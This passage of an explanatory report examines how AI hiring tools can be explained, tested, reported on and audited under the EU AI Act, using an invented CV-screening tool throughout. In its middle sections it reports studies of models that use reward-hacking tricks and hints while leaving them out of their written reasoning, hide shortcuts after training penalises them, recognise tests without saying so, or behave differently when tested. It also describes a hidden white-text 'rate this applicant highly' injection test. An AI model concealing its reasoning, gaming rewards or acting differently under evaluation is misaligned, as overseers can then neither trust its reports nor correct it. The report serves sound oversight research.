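Later that year, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, by Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju, offered an explanation for the conflicts. It showed that eight popular methods all fit a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. They differ in how they define the neighbourhood and how they measure the fit, and no method is best for every neighbourhood, so disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is broken. This answer is more useful to a developer, who can pick the method that suits the problem, than to the bookkeeper, who can't choose the method.

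Sebastian Bordt and colleagues made that difference central to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, also from 2022. A developer looking for a fault wants the explanation to be right, but a company explaining a rejection to the person it rejected may prefer an explanation that protects it from a lawsuit. Since no single post-hoc explanation is the correct one, the company can choose the method, its settings and the comparison group, and the recipient can't show that the choice was wrong. The vendor of the CV tool could use accurate numbers from the comparison with the top 30 to tell the bookkeeper that lack of experience was the main reason for her score.

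Bordt and colleagues concluded that such explanations can't achieve their legal purpose when the parties' interests conflict. An authority could limit the vendor's freedom by prescribing the method and the comparison group in advance. The choice would still be somewhat arbitrary, but the vendor could no longer make it after seeing the complaint. The paper's argument is also weaker against a specific counterfactual, such as "without the gap you would have scored 71". An authority with access to the tool can rerun it to check whether that statement is true, although the vendor can still choose which true statements to make.

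A later mathematical result supports the same preference. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for reasonably complex models, Shapley-based methods and some others can fail to do better than random guessing at certain tasks, such as inferring whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. The theorems don't show how often this happens in practice. The paper adds that once the question is defined precisely, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can work better.

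### Reasons the model writes itself

A language model can also write out reasons for its score. The CV tool might write "Solid candidate, but limited experience with the required ledger software", and a recruiter would probably find that more convincing than a table of Shapley values. But the model generates this sentence the way it generates any other text, and it may not match what determined the score.

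Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out a known influence on its answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so honest reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

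The researchers also trained models in settings where an unintended trick earned the full reward. The models learned to use the trick on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Exam questions with planted hints differ greatly from CVs, and both models are now old. But *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, found the same kind of omission in hiring that same year. In the study, models screened applicants whose CVs differed in signs of race or gender. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models could infer an applicant's group from clues such as the college attended,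 and their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias.

Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

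A vendor could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose its reviewers see the tool cite a "two-year career gap" as a reason for a low score, and the vendor trains it to stop giving such reasons. The phrase may disappear from the explanations while the gap continues to lower scores. The vendor should instead test whether scores still change when only the gap changes.

The newest models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

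Written reasons are still useful, and they work best as leads for a person to check. If the tool writes that the bookkeeper has no certificate when her CV lists one, the recruiter has found an error that a score of 61 alone would not have revealed. An employer that copies the tool's reasons into its reply to a rejected applicant risks giving her a fluent but wrong explanation.

### Looking inside the model

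Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings instead of its text. While a model processes a CV, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and every later step, including the score, depends on them. For years, much of the field aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together. A complete description would come close to explaining the bookkeeper's 61 points.

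Two of the leading teams have since moved away from that goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress. A year later, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He argues that safety work already needs interpretability to investigate why models misbehave and to detect problems they don't put into words.

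One of the more promising tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Closer reconstructions earn a greater reward, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

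The reward does not require the description to be true or even readable, so a description could in principle lead to a good reconstruction while misleading a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that descriptions became more informative during training. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested without writing this down. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods, which seems necessary for a tool trained this way.

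The descriptions can also reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the context. An inspector of the CV tool might find that the model had inferred the bookkeeper's gender from a CV that never stated it. That would justify further tests but not prove discrimination, because a model can represent a fact without using it in the score. Karvonen and Marks changed the activations associated with race and gender, and the differences in interview rates usually fell below 1%. Such an intervention shows that the information affected the decisions, which a description alone can't do.

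Some researchers are more optimistic about interpreting a model part by part. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that single neurons, the small computing units that many researchers had considered too tangled to interpret, can be described concisely and their behaviour predicted. The researchers' company, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Even if the conclusion is correct, an investigator would still have to work out how a great many neurons combined to produce one applicant's score.

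Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An employer should be at least as cautious about using such tools to justify a rejection. The vendor of the CV tool may not be able to use them. If it rents its model over the internet, it never receives the activations, so only the AI company could run the analysis.

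## Testing the system and reporting how it was tested

A vendor that can't look inside its model can still test how the CV tool behaves, and the AI Act requires it to document the tests. Under point 2(g) of Annex IV, the technical documentation must describe the testing and validation procedures, the main characteristics of the data, and the metrics used to assess accuracy, robustness, compliance with the Act's other requirements and potentially discriminatory effects. (Developers use validation data to choose between versions while they build a system, and test data to check the finished one.) The documentation must also include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

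The requirement to file "all" test reports should stop the vendor from leaving out unfavourable ones. But the Act doesn't require a report on every test, so an engineer could run a test, dislike the result and never write it up. The test logs are the better safeguard, provided the testing software creates them automatically and nobody can delete them unnoticed.

The vendor must also include test reports for changes it planned. For example, if it set limits for retraining the model every quarter, the file must show that each new model stayed within them. Points 3 and 4 of the annex also require the vendor to state the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for particular groups of people, and to explain why the chosen performance measures suit the system.

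The Act sets no pass mark for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires them to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The vendor of a CV-ranking system decides what level is appropriate, declares it in the instructions for use, and has to defend it if an authority disagrees. A single percentage for every system would make little sense, because a 5% error rate is far more serious in surgery than in sorting job applications. But a vendor that both sets the mark and runs the test has little reason to set it high. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which authorities could eventually compare the vendor's choice with. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings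 in the rules on those two requirements.

Robustness means that the tool copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Buscemi and colleagues list tests for it, including extreme loads, unusual cases, deliberately injected faults, checks for drift in the incoming data, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system. The vendor could save one CV in five layouts and check that the scores differ no more than they do when the same file is rerun. It could also hide the instruction "rate this applicant highly" in white text in a CV and check whether the score rises.

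For systems that keep learning in use, Article 15 also requires measures against feedback loops. If the vendor retrained the CV tool on the employer's recent shortlists, the new model would learn from choices the old model had largely made. A test against those same shortlists would then overstate the new model's performance, because it would largely measure agreement with the old model.

### Who sees the results

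The market surveillance authority has the most access. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires providers to give it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and as far as its tasks require. An inspector could therefore check whether any of the vendor's test applications also appear in the training data. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies and other tests and checks have failed to settle the matter.

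artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing the risk and exercising their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carries the argument that this favours secrecy in practice, because regulators have to meet a high and undefined threshold while a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. The express right to "full access" in Article 74 weakens that argument as far as inspectors are concerned. It is stronger for everyone else, since an authority that finds a poor test can't simply publish the vendor's report, although Article 78 leaves it free to issue warnings.

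According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use that the employer receives must state the level of accuracy against which the vendor tested the tool, the measures used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. The vendor must include the tool's performance for particular groups and information about the test data only "when appropriate". Article 13 gives the employer no right to see the test reports.

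The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers of most systems listed in Annex III to register them before sale, and *Article 71* opens most of the database to the public. The entry contains no test reports, but *Annex VIII* requires the provider to upload the electronic instructions for use, which include the declared accuracy. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for what appears to be a trial version of the database, also tells providers to have the instructions ready.

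| Information about the CV tool | Authority | Employer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy and the measure used | Yes | Yes, in the instructions | Yes, through the register |
| Accuracy for particular groups | Yes | "When appropriate" | Only if the instructions give it |
| Description of the test data | Yes | "When appropriate" | Only if the instructions give it |
| Signed test reports and logs | Yes | No right | No right |
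| The test data | Yes, where necessary | No right | No right |
| Source code | Only if other checks fall short | No right | No right |

The register has large gaps. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and their entries leave out the instructions for use. An asylum seeker therefore can't look up the accuracy of a system that helped assess her application. Providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally, and Article 49 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to.

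### What an outsider needs to judge a test

The bookkeeper might read in the register that the CV tool is "90% accurate, measured by agreement with recruiters". She could not tell from this whether 90% is good. To judge that, she would need a test report containing at least seven things.

| Part of the report | Entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| The claim | For office jobs, release 4.2 shortlists the applicants that recruiters would shortlist |
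| Choice of test items | 500 applications, 50 drawn at random from each of ten vacancies, at employers that supplied no training data |
| Version and settings | Release 4.2, with model M-17, instructions I-31 and a cut-off that shortlists 12% |
| Scoring rule | Correct if the tool and a majority of three recruiters, who have not seen the score, both shortlist or both reject |
| Comparison | Release 4.1, a single recruiter, and a program that rejects everyone |
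| Uncertainty | A 95% interval, and the spread between five reruns |
| Other tests | Two earlier runs on the same items, and an abandoned test on nursing jobs |

The choice of test items limits which conclusions the result can support. If the vendor had instead set aside 500 of its own 40,000 training applications for testing, the result would apply only to the six banks they came from.

The comparison can change what the number means. Suppose the recruiters would shortlist 60 of the 500 applicants. A program that rejected everyone would be right about the other 440, or 88%. The CV tool also shortlists 60 people and is right about 450 applicants, or 90%. It wrongly includes 25 people and wrongly leaves out 25, so it finds only 35 of the 60 applicants the recruiters wanted. A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy for a tool that misses more than two in five of the applicants the recruiters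 would choose.

Recruiters also disagree with each other. If a single recruiter matches the panel's decision on only 90% of applications, the tool does about as well as a person, and it would be unreasonable to demand a perfect score. If the figure is 97%, the employer would be buying a tool that does worse than its own recruiters.

### How certain the result is

Even a well-chosen sample differs from the next one by chance. For a share p of correct answers on n independent items, the usual approximate 95% interval is

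p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 90% on 500 items, the square root is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 0.0134. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.026, so the interval runs from about 87.4% to 92.6%. If the vendor repeated the test many times with new samples and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's true accuracy. A rival's advertised 91% on a similar test would therefore be only weak evidence that its tool is better. To halve the width of the interval, the vendor would need four times as many items.

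Results for smaller groups are much less certain. If 40 of the 500 applicants had a career gap and the tool was right about 36 of them, the same formula, which is crude for so few people, gives a range of roughly 81% to 99%. The vendor could therefore report "90% for both groups" even if the tool was considerably worse for people with gaps. To say anything useful about such a group, a vendor has to deliberately include more of its members in the test.

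The formula also assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The 500 applications come from ten vacancies, and if the tool misreads one advert, it may get many of that vacancy's applicants wrong. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent items the sample is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of applications per vacancy, and ρ measures how strongly mistakes within a vacancy are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With m = 50 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 500 applications give about as much information as 85 independent ones, and the interval widens to 83.6% to 96.4%. Readers can't see this loss of precision if a report gives the number of applications but not the number of vacancies.

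A confidence interval does not correct for a badly chosen sample. If the vendor tested the tool only on applications for office jobs, the interval describes its accuracy only for those jobs, however many applications the vendor used.

### Reporting duties for general-purpose models

The vendor builds on a language model that the AI company has also tested. Article 53 of the Act requires the company to document those tests and give the results to the AI Office on request. A model released under a free and open-source licence is exempt unless it poses systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* gives details of the required test documentation only for the most capable models, those with systemic risk. Their providers must describe their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the measures and how they identified limitations, and, where applicable, their adversarial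 testing.

Little of this has to reach the vendor. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which is subject to the same exemption, lists what companies that build on a model must receive. The list includes the model's architecture, its licence and information about the data used to test it, but not the test results. A vendor choosing between two language models has no right under this list to see how either did on a gender bias test, and would have to ask for the results in its written agreement with the supplier. It should run its own tests anyway, because a general bias test can't show what the model does when it follows the vendor's scoring instructions.

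artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises the transparency chapter of the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories commit to giving companies that build on their models the necessary documentation within 14 days, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. The chapter recommends publishing the documentation but doesn't require it.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains much more demanding commitments, which apply only to models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have such models. For each model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report with all evaluation results relevant to those risks. The report explains how the company ran and scored each test, how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and how the scores compare with those of people, where such a comparison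 applies. The AI Office normally gets it by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except those that national security law requires.

The signatory must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the company from showing only flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss grading errors. If the company had marked 10% of the answers wrongly, five samples would include at least one of those answers only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), while 50 samples would do so over 99% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more than five samples.

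The public may see far less of the report, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

### What companies publish in practice

Many AI companies also voluntarily publish reports, often called model cards or system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how these reports describe question-and-answer tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the exact model version tested, the quality of the marking, the number of runs and the human scores used for comparison. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a company can meet them with a poor test if the report lets readers see the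 test's flaws.

One of its criteria covers what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the company decided this before running the test. In the standard's example, a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, is strong evidence that the model can't give expert help in a laboratory, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it can, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than laboratory work. The CV vendor could do the same by writing down, before the test, which result would make it hold back a release.

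*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one report, but a report generally met far fewer for any one evaluation. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to any one evaluation, and the Opus report at most 11 of 23. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how the company had prompted the model, or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

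All three researchers helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score the reports differently. The models are also several generations old. But the researchers chose these reports for being among the most detailed of their time, so the typical report was probably worse.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of information, from training data to the effects of a model in use. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies tended to disclose test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

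The fall partly reflects changes to the index, because the researchers had rewritten many indicators and added companies, but some of it is a real drop in disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time. This is compatible with the index, since a company can write more about its safety tests while revealing less about its data.

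### How a test report can mislead

A company can report true results and leave out the ones that would change their meaning. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.)

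Choosing the best of many attempts has a similar effect. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A company that can keep its weaker scores private will look better than it is, even if all its variants are equally good.

If the vendor of the CV tool built 20 versions, each judging 90% of applicants correctly, and tested each on a fresh random sample of 500 applicants, chance alone would lift the best result to about 92.5% on average. The usual 95% confidence interval around that result would run from 90.2% to 94.8%, which excludes the true figure of 90%. Readers can allow for this only if they know about the other 19 tests.

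Scores also rise when a model has seen the test items in training, because it may remember the answers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues commissioned over 1,000 new problems in the style of a widely used mathematics test. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word.

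Readers usually can't check for this. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The CV vendor can compare its own 40,000 training applications with its 500 test applications, and should look for both identical files and people who applied twice. It can't search the AI company's training data, so the safest option is to test with recent applications that have never been online.

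A measure can also fail to detect a difference between models. In OpenAI's report on o3, both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends making them identify every correct answer, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling. A reader of OpenAI's report would therefore have concluded that o3 was no better at these problems than o1. SecureBio published its recommendation only after that report, so OpenAI can't have ignored it to hide the difference.

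A fuller report would reveal all of these problems but not every weakness of a test, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### How much to publish

The best argument for publishing test reports is that authorities can't find every mistake. An inspector may read the CV vendor's file once, if at all, while rivals, researchers and trade unions have their own reasons to study it. When the Code of Practice came out in July 2025, the people who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to increase the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Even with that many, a few specialists would have to judge tests in fields from virology to hacking. Wan and colleagues write that companies have little commercial reason to be very open, and they don't expect the market to change this for many of the subjects they examined.

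McCaslin and colleagues also point to companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Merck's case supports publication more directly than Volkswagen's does. Volkswagen's cars performed well in the official test and badly on the road, so a complete report of that test would have shown no problem. Researchers found the discrepancy by testing the cars themselves.

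Companies object that publishing test reports could reveal trade secrets, weaken security or spoil the test. These objections apply to some parts of a report more than others. A vendor's scoring instructions may be a trade secret worth protecting, but the fact that its tool missed 25 of 60 good applicants is only embarrassing. Security is a serious reason to withhold test questions about making a pathogen more dangerous. It is a much weaker reason in hiring, though a vendor might reasonably not disclose which hidden instructions still fool its tool.

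Publishing test questions is a problem when many companies share the test, because the questions end up in training data. A model can then score well from memory, which makes the test useless for everyone. This objection to publishing is weaker when the vendor wrote the test, because the vendor already knows the questions. It would be strongest for a test that an authority wrote to check vendors, and the authority should keep that test private until it has a replacement.

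The STREAM standard gives companies two ways to be open about their tests while keeping sensitive details secret. A company can publish a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out, so that readers can see how hard it is and what kind of answer it requires. Reed and colleagues note that releasing one question carries much less risk of contamination than releasing the whole test. If some details are too sensitive to publish at all, the company can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then confirms in the report what it has checked. Readers have to trust that body, but this is better than trusting the company alone.

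Cryptographic commitments, the digital seals that Kroll and colleagues proposed for decision rules, could help here too. Before the test, the vendor would publish a seal on the test items, the scoring rule and the result it expects, and later open the seal for an inspector. The inspector could then verify that the vendor changed none of these after seeing the scores, while the items stayed secret. The vendor would have to number its seals and account for every one, because it could otherwise seal 20 test plans and open only the one that went well.

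Privacy is the main obstacle to publishing the CV tool's test report in full, because the test items are real people's job applications. The vendor can replace them with a few invented examples and publish the rest of the report, including the failed and abandoned tests. The Act doesn't require this, but an employer can make it a condition of buying the tool.

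## Carrying out an audit

An employer that reads the CV vendor's test report still has only the vendor's word that the tests took place as described. An auditor checks such statements against evidence. Five kinds of auditor might check the CV tool.

| Auditor | Who decides to audit | What the auditor usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own staff | The vendor, though the law requires an assessment before sale | Everything the vendor has |
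| A paid outside auditor | The vendor or the employer, by contract | Whatever the contract allows |
| A notified body, an independent organisation that a Member State has designated to assess systems | Nobody, since the law requires it for certain systems | The technical documentation, the quality management system and the data |
| A market surveillance authority | The authority | The documentation and data, and the source code as a last resort |
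| Researchers acting without the vendor's consent | The researchers | What the tool reveals to outsiders |

No single group can observe everything an AI system does. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a company's own team has the deepest access, while researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests may not bring out. For example, researchers could send an employer that uses an AI hiring tool pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and count the interview invitations. They wouldn't need the vendor's help, but they couldn't tell whether the tool or a recruiter had caused any difference.

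### Who assesses a hiring tool before sale

Before sale, every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, leaves this check to the provider for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment. The CV vendor therefore follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring after sale match that documentation. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the tool's compliance. Verma and colleagues list hiring among the areas in which notified bodies assess systems, but Article 43(2) rules this out.

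The eighth area is biometrics. A provider of a face recognition system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which follows Annex VII. The EU had cited no standard on the technical requirements by late October 2026, so a provider that had to assess such a system now would need a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

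Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can also run its own tests and, if all other checks have proved insufficient, examine the trained model. Its certificate lasts at most four years for a system listed in Annex III, but the provider can have it extended after a reassessment.

A system that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to, such as AI in a surgical robot, goes through the assessment that the product's safety law requires. Notified bodies already working under those laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

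### The case for and against self-assessment

The Act's preamble presents self-assessment as a choice for an initial phase, because certifiers have limited experience outside product safety. Certification capacity is still short, and the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules partly because national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. If every hiring tool had to be assessed by a notified body, vendors with good tools might wait a long time to sell them. Vendors also know their own tools best and can correct faults as soon as they find them. An authority can still inspect a tool later and impose a fine.

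The main objection to letting a vendor audit itself is that it wants to pass. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how release dates pressure a company's safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a product early, and how close-knit teams stop voicing doubts. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to show the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from more outside audits, but the Boeing case doesn't depend on their judgement. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

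Later inspection also protects applicants less well than it protects passengers, because a faulty ranking is harder to notice than an aircraft crash. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the tool ranked the others, so she may have no reason to complain, and the authority may have no reason to inspect.

Cost is a reason to prefer self-assessment, though perhaps a weaker one than it seems. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even their lightest audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, or between 1% and 3% of the CV vendor's turnover. But their estimate is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and auditing one hiring tool should cost much less.

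The best argument for self-assessment is therefore the shortage of assessors, which should ease with time. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require that notified bodies assess hiring tools and the other self-assessed systems. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could judge how well internal control works much better if authorities audited a random sample of self-assessed tools and compared the results with the vendors' conclusions.

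### Fixing the claim and the criterion

Suppose the employer will renew its contract only if an outside auditor examines the CV tool, and the vendor agrees to pay for the audit. The auditor first has to decide exactly what to check and against what standard.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, sets out an influential model for internal audits. It has five stages, each with its own documentation requirements: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates the method with an invented consulting firm that checks its clients' projects against five AI principles the firm has adopted.

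An outside auditor can follow much the same order, but the company's own principles are too weak a criterion, because the company can write principles it already meets. Brundage and colleagues want criteria from regulation, standards and expert judgement as well as from the company's commitments, and they want the auditor to choose the measures. Their framework leaves out companies that only build on other companies' models, as the CV vendor does, but most of the procedure still applies.

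"The tool is fair" is too vague to audit. An auditor could check a more specific claim, such as "from April to June 2026, release 4.2 shortlisted women at least 80% as often as men". The auditor would still have to decide whether to count people who withdrew, and whether "shortlisted" means that the tool ranked them in the top 30 or that a recruiter invited them. These decisions can change the result, so the auditor should write them down before seeing any data, as scientists do when they register the plan of an experiment in advance.

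Auditors also have to translate legal requirements into checks. Buscemi and colleagues break the Act's duties into eleven requirements and match each with checks on the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product. For human oversight, their checks include confirming that a person can take control of the system and assessing whether staff can supervise it. All their oversight checks are controls rather than tests, so the CV tool could pass them all at an employer whose recruiters never open the 31st application. With the employer's consent, the auditor could add a test by planting ten excellent CVs below the shortlist and seeing whether any recruiter finds them.

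### What each kind of access can settle

The auditor and the vendor then have to agree on how much access the auditor will get. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights and activations, and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as documentation, code, training data and the company's own test results.

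| Access | What it can settle about the CV tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether a different name or a career gap changes the score of the CVs tried | Why the score changed, and what happens with other CVs |
| Grey-box | Whether a score of 61 was a clear result or almost a tie with 75 | Which information in the CV the model relied on internally |
| White-box | Whether scores change when the auditor suppresses the model's internal information about gender | Which data and decisions made the model this way |
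| Outside-the-box | Whether the recruiters' grades were biased, and whether the vendor followed its own procedures | How the tool treats CVs unlike those in the records |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses *grey-box* differently, to mean what a company using someone else's model holds, such as logs and prompts, but not the model's weights. The contract between the vendor and the auditor should therefore list the actual files and permissions.

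Black-box tests provide concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, whatever kind of model it uses, an advantage that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) emphasises. The paper considers black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. If the bookkeeper's score rises by nine points when the auditor removes only the career gap, and reruns vary by much less, the vendor can't use documentation to dismiss this result.

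Failing to find a fault proves much less than finding one, because nobody can try every possible CV. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs for those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input would move the score most instead of guessing, which makes rare failures easier to find.

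Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for flattery in conversations. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt than finding no flattery in the conversations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

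The paper's title is right about rare or hidden failures, but whether an auditor needs white-box access depends on the claim being checked. For a claim about how often the CV tool shortlisted women last spring, the records are more useful than the weights. Full access to the model also wouldn't show the auditor that all the graded applications came from banks.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information and time as separate from access to the model. It reports that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who has the weights for only three days may learn less than one who can only query the model but has two months to do so.

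Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest running the auditor's tests on the company's servers through an interface that never releases the weights, or having auditors work on site under confidentiality agreements. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. These precautions wouldn't help if the CV vendor rents its language model, since it can't grant access to weights it doesn't have. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit of a company building on another's model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

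### Sampling records and repeating tests

The auditor should draw the sample of log records, because the vendor could pick clean ones. If 2% of the records are faulty, a random sample of 150 will include at least one faulty record about 95% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). The auditor traces each sampled record back to the release, the model, the training run and the person who approved it. The auditor should also check that every applicant on the employer's list appears in the log, since a sample drawn from the log can't include applicants who are missing from it.

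The vendor may refuse to hand over some records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw negative conclusions about a company that refuses access without adequate justification. Otherwise, a vendor with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating.

Next, the auditor confirms that the release under test is the one employers use, then repeats some of the vendor's tests. The vendor reported that the tool was right about 450 of 500 applications. If the auditor's rerun gives 447, the difference may be no larger than the usual variation between reruns. A result of 420 would need an explanation. The vendor might have reported the best of several runs or tested a different release.

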